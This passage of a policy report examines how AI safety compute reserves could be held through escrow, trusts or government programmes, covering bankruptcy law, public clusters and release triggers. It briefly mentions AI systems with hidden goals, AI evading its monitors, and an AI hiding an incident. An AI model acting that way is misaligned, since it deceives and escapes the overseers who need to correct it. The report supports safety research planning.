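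The third grant is about the size of the reserve in this section's example, 10,000 GPUs for six months, which is worth $109.5 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A funder that recalled its chips before any team had passed the first two stages would give a hundred-million-dollar budget to an untested process. The proposal acknowledges that the stages rely on a measurable stand-in for safety, such as the number of serious flaws an AI finds in a model, and that a process can get better at raising this number without making anything safer.

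Some research also takes time that more compute can't shorten. If half of a project consists of steps that have to happen in order, ten times the compute shortens the project only to 55% of its original length. Cotra gave the example of a deep theoretical problem that needs three or four successive insights. A hundred AIs can look for the first insight in parallel, but none of them can start on the second until one of them has found the first. An agreement between the United States and China would probably also take time, because people from both countries would still need to meet.

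A funder can start the slow work early by giving a safety team constant use of a small part of the reserve. If the team had 500 of the 10,000 GPUs, the funder would forgo another $7.7 million a year in interruptible rent. The team could test its methods, settle its agreements with developers and begin the longest experiments years before the funder recalled the other 9,500 chips.

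## Escrow agents, trusts and other custodians

A developer will find it harder to drop a rule that reserved chips run only safety research if an outside custodian holds the reserve and can refuse to give it back. The custodian's power to refuse depends on the legal form, and some forms that look secure fail if the developer goes bankrupt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company are all American, so the relevant law is mostly US federal bankruptcy law and trust law, which varies by state.

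### Four ways to hold a reserve

In escrow, a depositor hands an asset to an agent, who passes it to a named beneficiary if an agreed event occurs. In a trust, a trustee owns the asset but must use it for other people or for a stated purpose. In simple custody, a bank or data center looks after an asset that still belongs to its customer. A restricted gift belongs to the charity that receives it, but the charity may spend it only on what the donor specified.

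| Form | Who owns the asset | Who may direct it | Who can sue | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Usually the depositor, until release | The agent, under instructions that the depositor and beneficiary can change together | The depositor and the beneficiary | Release, return, or an agreement to cancel |
| Trust | The trustee | The trustee, within the trust's terms | The beneficiaries or, if the trust has only a purpose, an enforcer or a state official | On the terms of the trust, or by court order |
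| Simple custody | The customer | The customer | The customer | Whenever the customer asks |
| Restricted gift | The charity | The charity, within the restriction | The state attorney general, and sometimes the donor | When the charity has spent the gift |

Simple custody gives outsiders almost no assurance, because the lab can ask for its chips back at any time. An escrow can be undone if the beneficiary agrees, and a small research group that hopes for more of the lab's money may well agree to return the deposit. A restricted gift is harder to reverse. Under the statute that nearly every US state uses for charitable funds, a donor and a charity can agree to lift a restriction, but the money must still go to the charity's own purposes. The lab could let the charity stop funding safety research, but it couldn't take the money back to spend on capabilities.

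The four forms also differ in what they can hold:

| Asset | Escrow | Trust | Simple custody | Restricted gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | In storage, but agents rarely run them | Yes, with a data center to run them | Yes | Yes, with a data center to run them |
| Capacity contract | Only if the provider agrees to take the agent's orders | Yes, if the provider accepts the transfer | No, since the lab remains the provider's customer | Yes, if the provider accepts the transfer |
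| Cloud credits | Only if the provider lets the agent release them | Yes, if they are transferable | No, since they stay in the lab's account | Yes, if they are transferable |
| Access keys | Yes, and this is common | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the charity also gets the right to use them |

Credits and capacity contracts are awkward to deposit because each is a provider's promise to a particular customer. It would be simpler for the provider to issue credits to the trust or charity from the start.

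### What escrow companies already offer

Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a software developer deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to the developer's client if the developer becomes insolvent, stops supporting the product or seriously breaches the contract. Escode now also offers escrow for AI model weights. Its *SaaS Escrow* agreements, available in 17 jurisdictions, can also cover cloud account credentials, as can Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*.

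A lab could deposit its best model with an existing service for outside safety researchers to use later. The lab would have to replace the weights whenever it trained a better model, and somebody would have to check that the deposited copy ran.

Credentials alone are a much weaker deposit. They give the custodian access to an account but no money to pay its bills, and the lab could change the password or move its chips to another account.

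The usual terms are also too narrow for research. According to Escode's *Please Release My Software Escrow*, the agreement ends once the agent has processed a release, and the client may use the material only to keep getting the benefits of its original contract. A safety group would want permission to retrain the model and try to break it. It should get that permission in writing at the start, because negotiating more rights with a bankrupt developer may conflict with bankruptcy law.

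### If the developer goes bankrupt

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property goes into an estate for the benefit of its creditors. The U.S. Code's *Property of the estate* (2011) defines the estate to include whatever the company owned, "wherever located and by whomever held", so moving chips to somebody else's building doesn't protect them from creditors. In *United States v. Whiting Pools, Inc* (1983), the tax authority had seized a company's equipment the day before the company filed, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the estate could get it back.

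If a lab gives property away outright, for example by transferring cash to an outside trustee and keeping no right to it, that property normally stays out of the lab's bankruptcy estate.

The trustee could also go bankrupt, but its creditors can't take what it holds for others. A federal appeals court explained, in a decision that Justia reproduces, that a bankruptcy estate gets only the rights the debtor had, so it holds trust property subject to the beneficiaries' interest. In *Lauren Helbling vs. Millard P. Thomas, et al* (2013), before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio, a man said that his son and daughter held a property in trust for him and that he had paid the mortgage and taxes. No one disputed that the debtor had legal title, but the court ruled that title alone was not enough for the estate to win without a trial.

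A lab could try to use the same rule by declaring itself the trustee of part of its own cluster. It would then have to be clear which chips belonged to the trust. Comments in the Kansas Judicial Council's edition of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute most states have adopted in some form, advise re-registering each asset in the owner's name as trustee. Attaching a list of assets instead is valid, but it can make ownership hard to prove later. Even with perfect records, the lab would still operate the chips, so this is the weakest kind of trust for a reserve.

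If a lab goes bankrupt after placing a deposit in escrow, the bankruptcy estate takes whatever interest the lab still had in it. That might be only the right to get the deposit back if the release condition never occurs, but a dispute over that interest could outlast crunch time. In the bankruptcy of N.S. Garrott & Sons (OpenJurist), the bankruptcy court ordered a disputed fund to be handed over in February 1984. Another court upheld the order six months later, and the losing parties appealed again.

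Gifts carry a further risk because federal law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover gifts the company made while insolvent in the two years before it filed. State laws often reach back four years. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder had given $6.5 million that year to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new managers were considering whether they could recover it. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the managers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Habryka noted in *Habryka's Quick takes* that one charity, EV US, asked a court to approve a settlement that returned all $22.5 million FTX had given it in 2022.

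A lab should therefore fund a reserve early, while it is clearly solvent. If it made a deposit in January 2027, the two-year federal period would run until January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Each later deposit would start its own two-year period.

### Unfinished contracts and unspent credits

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11*, a bankrupt lab's estate can keep the lab's capacity contract, abandon it or transfer it to somebody else, with the court's approval. To keep the contract, the estate has to make up missed payments or show that it promptly will. In a reorganization, it can usually wait to decide until the court confirms a plan for the company, though the court can set an earlier deadline. In the meantime, the provider can't cancel just because the lab is bankrupt.

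A lab that wants a safety trust to have its chips if it becomes insolvent has to transfer its capacity contract to the trust while the lab is still financially healthy. A clause in the contract that passes the chips to the trust upon insolvency would probably fail, because bankruptcy law overrides terms that change a company's contract rights solely because of its insolvency.

A solvent lab may find it harder to transfer its reserved compute than a bankrupt one would. If the contract forbids transfers, a solvent lab needs the provider's consent to give the contract to a trust. A bankrupt lab's estate can usually sell the same contract without consent if it shows that the buyer will meet its obligations. Some contracts are exceptions, because other law protects the provider from having to accept a different customer. Where no exception applies, a provider could stop a lab from giving its reserve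 to safety researchers, and if the lab later went bankrupt, its estate could sell the reserve to a rival lab to pay creditors.

A trust that relies on the lab's own promise of compute is in a worse position. If the estate abandons that promise, the law treats this as a breach that happened just before the bankruptcy, and the trust normally becomes an unsecured creditor. For example, a trust that had prepaid $109.5 million for time on the lab's cluster, and received none of it, might get back 20 cents on the dollar, or $21.9 million. Unspent credits with the lab would be treated the same way. Credits with an outside cloud company would survive the lab's bankruptcy if they belonged to the trust, but if they belonged to the lab, they would go to the estate, subject to the provider's terms.

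Software clients are better protected. When a bankrupt developer's estate abandons a license, the client can choose to keep its rights to the intellectual property, including those under a supplementary agreement. Virginia IT Agency's *Bankruptcy of supplier* therefore recommends stating in an escrow agreement that it is supplementary to the license. Model weights may well qualify for this protection, but GPU-hours are a service, so a group with deposits of both could keep the model but lose the compute needed to run it.

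### Who sues on behalf of a purpose

Most trusts need an identifiable beneficiary, so that someone can take the trustee to court. AI safety research is an activity, so it can't be a beneficiary. The Uniform Trust Code has two exceptions that could accommodate it, one for charitable trusts and one for trusts with other lawful purposes.

A charitable trust can support education, health or anything else "beneficial to the community", a category that goes back to an English statute of 1601. Safety research would probably qualify if the trust publishes it for everyone, but it might not if it mostly makes one company's products safer to sell.

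The larger problem is enforcement. The state attorney general can sue, as can people with a special interest in the trust, but attorneys general oversee many charities and have little reason to know whether an experiment is about safety or capabilities. The Uniform Trust Code also lets the creator of a charitable trust sue to enforce it. That would help if the creator were an outside donor, but a lab that created the trust would also be the party that gained most from a breach.

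As an alternative, Section 3556 of Delaware's trust law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows a trust for any declared purpose that is possible to achieve, charitable or not. The trust document can name an enforcer, who may sue the trustee and by default has a legal duty to act in the trust's interest. If no enforcer is left, Delaware's Court of Chancery appoints one.

Under the same section, anyone with more than a general public interest in the trust's purpose can normally ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the trust document can give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. If a lab gave this right to a friendly former employee, the trust would be valid but probably nobody would enforce it. It would be better to choose an independent safety organization and put enough money in the trust to pay for a lawsuit.

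### A trust for 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a lab has a three-year, $657 million contract for 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour. It wants a trust to provide the GPUs for safety research for six months at crunch time and rent them out for the other two and a half years. At the interruptible rate of $1.75, the trust would lose about $164 million on the rentals, and the six months of research would cost another $109.5 million. The lab therefore gives the trust the contract and $300 million, which leaves about $26 million for the trustee, technical staff and legal costs.

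| Step | What happens | Is the cloud provider's consent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The lab and trustee sign a Delaware purpose trust that lists the permitted research and names the enforcers | No |
| Assignment | The lab transfers its rights under the capacity contract | Yes, if the contract restricts transfers |
| Payment | The trust takes over the rent | Yes, if the lab wants to stop being liable for it |
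| Cash | The lab pays in $300 million | No |
| Waiting | The trustee rents the chips to others on short notice | Yes, unless the contract already allows subletting |
| Release | The trustee recalls the chips and gives the chosen researchers access | Yes, unless the contract already allows outside users |
| Closing | The trustee gives any leftover money to a named charity | No |

The provider will probably agree to the assignment only if the lab guarantees the rent. The trust has $300 million and could owe $657 million if it found no tenants, while the lab has much more money. A guarantee doesn't give the lab any control over the chips, so the trust loses nothing by accepting it. The guarantee would be worth much less if the lab went bankrupt.

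The contract also needs a clause that stops the lab and the provider from changing it without the trustee's consent. Since the trust becomes the customer, the provider should take instructions only from the trustee. The administrator accounts should move to the trustee's staff on the day of the assignment, so that the lab can't still log in to a reserve it no longer owns.

The list of permitted research could include testing AI systems for hidden goals and developing ways to supervise automated researchers, and could exclude training any model the lab plans to sell. Under Delaware law, the trustee can use the property only for its intended purpose. A vague purpose would leave the enforcer with little to argue in court, so the list should be more detailed than OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

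Leftover money shouldn't go back to the lab. If it did, the lab would gain from every month the trustee didn't release the reserve, and might argue that crunch time hadn't started.

If the provider refused the trust as a customer, the lab could promise the trustee GPU-hours instead. The Uniform Trust Code allows a trust to consist of an enforceable promise, and if the first trustee resigns, a successor can enforce it. But the lab would still control the chips, and in a bankruptcy its estate could abandon the promise.

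### How an irrevocable trust can change

Under California's *Probate Code section 15400*, published by Public.Law, the creator of a trust can revoke it unless the document expressly makes it irrevocable. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, and a lab there that omitted that provision could cancel the whole arrangement. The rule can apply because the creator is based in California or signed the document there, so choosing Delaware law may not exempt a lab in San Francisco.

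Delaware lets the creator, trustee and beneficiaries of an irrevocable trust change it by agreement. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so by default every serving enforcer has to state in writing that they consent or don't object. Any one of three independent enforcers could therefore block a change, but a sole enforcer who was close to the lab would provide no real check. The trust document can change this default, so an outsider has to read all of it before relying on the enforcers' vetoes.

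Delaware's Court of Chancery can also modify or end a purpose trust in some circumstances and redirect the property in line with the creator's purposes. Under the *2023 Delaware Code* (Justia, 2023), the trust's terms can override this power. A lab could name a second use for the compute in those terms, such as defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, in case the original research became impossible. Otherwise, a judge might have to decide which uses are close enough to AI safety, possibly during crunch time.

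Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, has powers that have no end date but can be amended. An outsider assessing a reserve held in trust should therefore ask who can amend the trust as well as who can revoke it.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The closest thing to an independent store of safety compute is a cluster that the Center for AI Safety provides free to outside researchers. In 2023 it supported 63 projects and more than 200 researchers, according to the Center's tax filing as republished in Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. In user surveys, 70% of respondents said their projects would not have been possible at the same scale without it. The program cost $2.8 million that year, or about $1.25 per GPU-hour, including support staff, if all 256 of its A100 chips were available all year.

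The Center still listed 256 GPUs in April 2025, but by November 2026 it listed 80. It doesn't seem to have explained the drop publicly. WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage, says in its case study *Center for AI Safety* that the chips are in Oracle's cloud, so the Center presumably rents them and can shrink the cluster by renting fewer machines. Oracle's A100 machines have eight GPUs each, so the cluster would have gone from 32 machines to 10.

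Higher rents could be part of the reason, but probably not all of it. If A100 rents had risen by almost 60% in a year, as H100 rents did, a fixed budget that once paid for 256 GPUs would still have paid for 160. The FTX claim is an unlikely explanation, since the Center still listed the full cluster well over a year after FTX's managers started looking at the gift. The Center may have had less money for the program, or its users may have wanted newer chips.

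By 2025 the Center was accepting new outside users only if they had AI safety grants from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, has also been closed to everyone at times. None of this breaks any known promise by the Center. The cluster is for present-day research, and its independence from AI labs is valuable for that. But a reserve for crunch time would need a contract or trust that prevented its holder from cutting it by two-thirds without anyone else's consent.

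### Holding grants in escrow

A 2026 proposal on an online forum applied escrow to safety funding more generally. Donors would put grants to AI labs in escrow, and a lab would get the money only after proving how it had used its compute. The evidence would come from sensors on identifiable chips and from a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. An automated auditor would also monitor the lab's models for forbidden actions. If it detected one, or if the chip records didn't match, payments would stop within milliseconds.

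A commenter replied that donors mostly fund particular projects at universities, nonprofits and small research teams, while labs pay for their own safety work out of revenue. Putting donations in escrow would therefore not affect the labs' main source of money. The commenter thought verifying compute was very promising, but mainly as a tool for governments that regulate AI development.

The reply is right about where the money comes from. An escrow could still put pressure on a lab if the lab deposited its own money and would lose it by breaking its promise. The forfeited money should then go to outside safety researchers, because freezing it would punish the lab by reducing the research that the deposit was meant to fund. Stopping a payment within milliseconds would not be much use if the alarm were false, since a safety team could lose its compute in the middle of an experiment. For a reserve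 that a lab expects to use once, it would be worth waiting a few days for the trustee to check the evidence and avoid that mistake.

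## Compute held or called up by governments

A government can supply compute for safety research without waiting for a lab to provide it. It can own or fund the machines, buy or be given time on other people's machines, or arrange in advance to call up private capacity in an emergency.

| Model | Example | What the government can do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Public machines | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol | Decide who uses the chips for as long as they work |
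| Bought or donated time | A million GPU-hours that the company Voltage Park gave to an American research program | Allocate the hours until they run out |
| Capacity called up in an emergency | The National Strategic Computing Reserve, a US plan | Nothing, unless the owners have agreed or a law compels them |

No government seems to hold compute in reserve specifically for AI safety research in a critical period. The nearest precedent for quickly redirecting a lot of compute comes from the COVID-19 pandemic.

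### Pooling supercomputers in 2020

In March 2020 the US government, IBM and several universities and cloud companies set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers studying the virus free time on supercomputers. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. They helped run it, but they are frank about what went wrong.

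The consortium came together in about a week. IBM took the idea to the White House on March 17, and the consortium was announced on March 22. The first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started two days later. The members had no time for legal agreements, so they declared that they would provide their machines and expertise free, at their own risk and without liability to one another.

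A panel of scientists judged each proposal on its potential benefit, technical feasibility, need for a supercomputer, compute requirements and the team's experience. A second group, drawn from the machines' owners, matched the good proposals with suitable machines. Researchers then went through the host's approval process, which usually took a day or two. The process was fast largely because it borrowed a system that the National Science Foundation (NSF) already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year.

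The consortium grew to 43 members, whose machines had about 50,000 GPUs. That figure counts whole machines, though, and the owners kept using them for other things. The consortium never connected the machines to a common accounting system, so it had no overall record of how many GPU-hours its researchers got. PRACE, a European supercomputing association that ran a similar program, did count what it awarded. HPCwire (2020) gives its total by that December as more than 500 million core-hours for 30 projects, chosen from 83 proposals. (A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour, a much smaller unit than a GPU-hour.)

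The American consortium supported about 115 projects, which had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. One team identified three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious. But Brase and colleagues call the direct effect on the pandemic mixed. Work on patient care, which could have helped soonest, did worse than basic science. They suggest that medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, couldn't get enough patient data and had weak links to front-line medicine.

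The lack of legal agreements also limited the consortium to research that anyone could publish, which excluded much of the private work on treatments. A safety program set up the same way at crunch time would have trouble running a developer's secret model or studying anything too dangerous to publish.

The machines were already busy before the pandemic, so other scientists lost the compute that went to COVID-19 research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledges that the shift delayed other research and overloaded the staff involved, but doesn't quantify either effect. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium reports in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* that it stopped taking requests on May 1, 2022.

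### A blueprint for a standing reserve

The Council, which coordinates science policy across US agencies, wanted the agreements ready before the next emergency. Its 2021 blueprint proposes a program office that would recruit machine owners from government, universities and industry, sign contracts with them, and write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve. A separate federal body would approve each activation. The office would hold at least one exercise a year so that machine operators and the people who need the machines would already know each other.

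The office would cost about $2 million a year, and a shared software platform another $2 million. The chips would cost far more. The blueprint estimates that an agency would have to spend an extra 20% on computing each year to have enough for emergencies.

One of its options for using that money avoids leaving chips idle. When an owner installs a machine, the government would pay for extra capacity, which the owner could use for its ordinary work. In return, the owner would give up a much larger fraction of the machine in an emergency. Suppose a university plans a cluster of 1,000 GPUs and the government pays for 200 more. In an emergency the university hands over 600, which leaves it 400 short of its original plan. If the emergency lasts six months, the university loses 200 GPU-years of work, the same amount that the extra chips provide in one year of ordinary use.

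A safety funder could copy this arrangement by paying for a fifth of a university cluster in return for a contractual claim on half of it at crunch time. Unlike the owner of recallable chips, the funder would not need to find tenants or offer them a discount.

The Council compares its reserve to the US Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews the military can call on in wartime. In both cases, the assets do useful work and the crews stay in practice until the government needs them. The comparison fits crunch time less well. The blueprint is meant for emergencies such as hurricanes, pandemics and chemical spills, when a cloud company has no special reason to want its chips back. At crunch time, the chips could be worth more to their owners than ever before, so a reserve that relied on volunteers would be at its weakest.

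Under the blueprint, users should also plan to release their data and code publicly. That would suit much safety research, but not a study of how an AI evades its monitors.

### Five years later

The National Strategic Computing Reserve is still mostly a plan. On August 21, 2024, a research institute in Washington brought together 20 experts, mainly from government agencies, to discuss how it might work. Cohen and Patel (2024) published the results that December in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*. The two scenarios the group discussed, a liquefied natural gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, did not involve AI.

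The participants did not settle which emergencies should trigger the reserve. The federal disaster agency had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time, too many to trigger the reserve for each one, but waiting for another emergency on the scale of COVID-19 would be too strict. They also debated whether the reserve should only support research or also help run the response, for example by planning evacuation routes.

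The biggest obstacle they found was legal. Engineers could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but giving an agency the authority to share its machines could take months and might require an act of Congress or a presidential order, even in a crisis. Cotra thinks crunch time may last a year or less, so a government that waited until it began to seek that authority could miss much of it.

A workshop followed on March 4 and 5, 2025. *DECIDE Workshop Preread* (2025), from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, describes the workshop's subject as computer support for high-stakes decisions under uncertainty, with the results meant to feed into the reserve. NITRD lists no later activity and no machines. It describes a pilot program office that includes the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NSF and the National Institutes of Health, and whose task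 is still to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. NITRD now takes the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies as its model. The Merchant Marine is a better comparison, because GPU-hours can't be stored the way vaccines can.

### What public researchers can use now

The main American program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on machines belonging to federal agencies and companies. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026). The National Science Foundation says the pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, and it is now making the program permanent. It awarded $35 million for a new operations center (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, and it goes mainly to coordination and user support.

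Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's total capacity at around 3.77 exaflops, a secondhand figure. If that refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the program has about as much computing power as 3,800 H100s. Voltage Park's gift of a million H100-hours, which NSF announced, is enough to run 114 H100s for a year. NSF does not appear to have earmarked any share of NAIRR for AI safety.

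The UK relies more on its own machines. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, according to the OECD. Running all year, they provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists a second machine, Zenith, at Cambridge. Researchers and companies can apply for time by three public routes, which Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out:

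| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organizations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

None of these allocations could serve as a reserve. A team that won the maximum of 1.4 million GPU-hours would have to use them within a year. It probably couldn't save them for the end of that year either, since the UK government imposes usage quotas over each project's life to keep demand predictable. The government has budgeted up to 8 million GPU-hours for the whole Open Access call, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

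*AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from the UK's research funding agency, UKRI, lists its priority areas as materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven research. AI safety isn't on the list, although a safety team could perhaps argue that its work counts as AI-driven research.

In 2023 the UK government promised its own AI safety researchers, the Frontier AI Taskforce (now the AI Security Institute), "priority access" to public compute. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* repeats the promise. This is the closest any of these programs comes to reserving a share for safety, but priority could mean anything from a place near the front of the queue to a right to stop other people's jobs. The government doesn't seem to have published how many GPU-hours the Institute may claim, or whether its priority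 has changed since 2023. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the government is keeping its promise. OpenAI's staff had the same difficulty with the 20% pledge.

### Compared with a frontier lab

Public machines are far smaller than those of the leading developers. The right-hand column below shows how long the 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic rented from xAI at Colossus 1 would take to supply the same number of GPU-hours, ignoring differences between chips.

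| Source of compute | GPU-hours | Equivalent time on Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | 1 million | 4.5 hours |
| The UK's Open Access call | 8 million | 36 hours |
| Isambard-AI for a full year | 47.7 million | 9 days |

The gap looks similar when measured in dollars. At mid-October 2026 rental prices for H100s, a year of Isambard-AI would be worth about $131 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to that much roughly every 29 hours.

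In a June 2025 call for researchers, the UK government (2025) cited the Prime Minister's £1 billion commitment to expand the country's compute twenty-fold in five years. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, half as many as Colossus 1. Twenty-fold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year, while Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year. Public compute would therefore keep shrinking relative to a frontier lab's even if the UK kept its promise.

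Even so, 47.7 million GPU-hours is slightly more than the 43.8 million in the earlier example of 10,000 GPUs for six months. Isambard-AI would need eleven months to supply those 43.8 million hours, even if no one else used it. A machine of this size could support independent safety teams that check some of the labs' work, but it couldn't replace research inside the labs.

### OpenAI's case for a national reserve

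OpenAI has asked governments to hold much more compute. Its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) proposes an "American AI Leadership Reserve", which would secure compute through long-term contracts. In a November 6, 2025 post reproduced by CIOL, Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its own data centers. He thought it did make sense for governments to build a "strategic national reserve of computing power" (quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*). According to The Decoder (2025), his condition was that the benefits go to public institutions.

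The most detailed proposal for government-controlled compute is a letter to congressional leaders from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026). Lehane asks for chips, data centers, power and operators that the government would control and keep up to date, and compares them to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The stated purposes are national security, cyber defense and keeping America's lead in AI, and do not include safety research.

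OpenAI would benefit from such a reserve, since the government would need models to run on it. In its 2025 proposal, OpenAI also openly states that it wants to reassure investors in American data centers. But Lehane has a good point about timing. New models arrive every few months and data centers take much longer to build, so a government that waits until it needs compute will be too late.

According to the letter, Los Alamos National Laboratory already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado, so it could run OpenAI's o3 there when that was one of the company's best models. This is evidence that a developer may trust a nuclear weapons laboratory with its weights even if it would refuse to put them on a charity's chips. A government might therefore be the best outside owner of compute for safety research that needs the weights, provided it allowed that research on its secure machines.

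### Whether governments keep their word better than companies

A government has some advantages over a lab in holding a compute reserve. It doesn't sell AI, so it loses no customers by giving chips to safety research, and it can pay for machines that no charity could afford. But it has to pass budgets, survive elections and deal with several emergencies at once.

Government budgets are slow to provide compute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes intelligence agencies that couldn't run the newest version of ChatGPT because they hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years for the right chips. In May 2026 the White House approved a $9 billion request, slightly less than Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter, but Congress still had to agree. Even with the money, the agencies faced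 a long wait for data centers secure enough for classified work. If spy agencies have this much trouble, a safety institute should not expect to get a large cluster within a six-month crunch time.

The administration also moved $800 million from other uses to buy capacity sooner, without waiting for Congress. A government could use the same flexibility to fund safety research quickly, but officials could just as easily use it to take that money away.

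Public compute infrastructure can survive a change of administration. NAIRR began under President Biden in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, but NSF made it permanent under President Trump. Individual projects were less secure. Starting in April 2025, NSF canceled many grants that the new administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes.

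British policy shows a similar pattern. In 2023 the government presented Isambard-AI partly as a tool for its safety researchers. By June 2025 its call for projects gave priority to fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defense and national security. Companies backed by a government investment fund can now get up to a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The machine is still as useful, but more people have a claim on it. A safety reserve is more likely to fail this way, since a government can repurpose a machine without losing any of the money it spent, and so can a lab with a take-or-pay contract.

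Competition for compute would be strongest in a crisis. The pandemic consortium is an encouraging precedent because it redirected supercomputers within days, before anyone had signed a contract, but it worked because nearly everyone agreed on what the emergency was. In an AI crisis, some officials might think the emergency was a loss of control over AI, while others might think it was a wave of cyberattacks or a foreign government about to take the lead. The second group would want the same chips, and in the United States it would include intelligence agencies that were already short of them.

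A government that believes it is in a race also faces the lab's original problem, with a rival country in place of the rival lab. A safety program would have to withstand arguments like the one in Lehane's letter, which warns that America's lead "cannot be taken for granted".

Unlike companies, governments can legislate. If an act of Parliament gave the AI Security Institute a tenth of Isambard-AI, the Institute would have about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, or 545 chips running constantly. A later Parliament could repeal the act, but only openly and by a vote, whereas ministers could probably end the Institute's current priority with a letter.

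## Who can release the reserve and who can seize it

Whoever holds a reserve needs a rule for when researchers may start using it. The release condition is the event or decision that opens the reserve, and a keyholder is a person or body that must consent before it opens. Strict rules make it harder for a lab to divert the reserve to other uses, but they can prevent researchers from using it during crunch time. Some parties could also take or block the compute without the keyholders' consent.

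### What could open the reserve

AI companies already make some plans that depend on future events. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director, Chris Painter, describes safety policies that set out when a company should tighten its security as its AI improves. A reserve could use similar triggers, but every trigger can go wrong.

| Trigger | Too early | Too late | Never |
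|---|---|---|---|
| A date | People still do most AI research | Crunch time started the year before | Somebody keeps postponing it |
| A capability score | The AI does well on tests but can't do research | The lab tests only the models it releases | The tests stop registering progress |
| Measured automation of AI research | AI does only the routine work | The lab reports its figures months afterwards | The lab stops reporting |
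| An incident | The incident has little to do with AI research | The harm has already happened | The lab, or the AI, hides it |
| A vote | The voters panic | They argue for months | They deadlock |

A date is the hardest trigger to dispute. Dean and Larsen use one in their plan to move compute away from capability research, which would start in January 2027 with a cap of 15%. They estimate the plan would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. But a fixed date suits a reserve less well than a cap, because a reserve runs out while a cap can stay in force for as long as necessary. Suppose crunch time lasts six months and is equally likely to start at any point from 2027 through 2030. A six-month reserve that opens on a fixed date in that period has about one chance in eight of covering at least half of crunch time. A date is more useful as a backstop that opens the reserve if nothing else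 has.

A trigger based on measured automation fits the reserve's purpose more closely, but the choice of measure matters a lot. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A reserve set to open at a fivefold increase in code shipped would already be open. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would rather know what fraction of code changes are mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI, since that also shows how much a lab defers to its AI. She considers faster discovery inside a lab the clearest signal, but a very late one.

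Large incidents are easy to notice, but they may be the wrong kind to trigger a release. ptd suggests that the most damaging AI attack so far is the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. That hack would have triggered a reserve set to open after any AI attack costing more than $1 billion, but a cryptocurrency theft is little evidence of whether AI is about to automate research.

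### 25% at 205 points

ptd wants companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with the share rising after that. The number comes from another comparison with nuclear power. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear disaster at $700 billion, and notes that the strongest public model at the time of the Binance hack scored 169. A gain of five points used to go with a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI could complete, so ptd assumes that five points also doubles the danger. Going from $3–6 billion to $700 billion takes about seven or eight doublings. That adds 34 to 39 points, for a score between 203 and 208.

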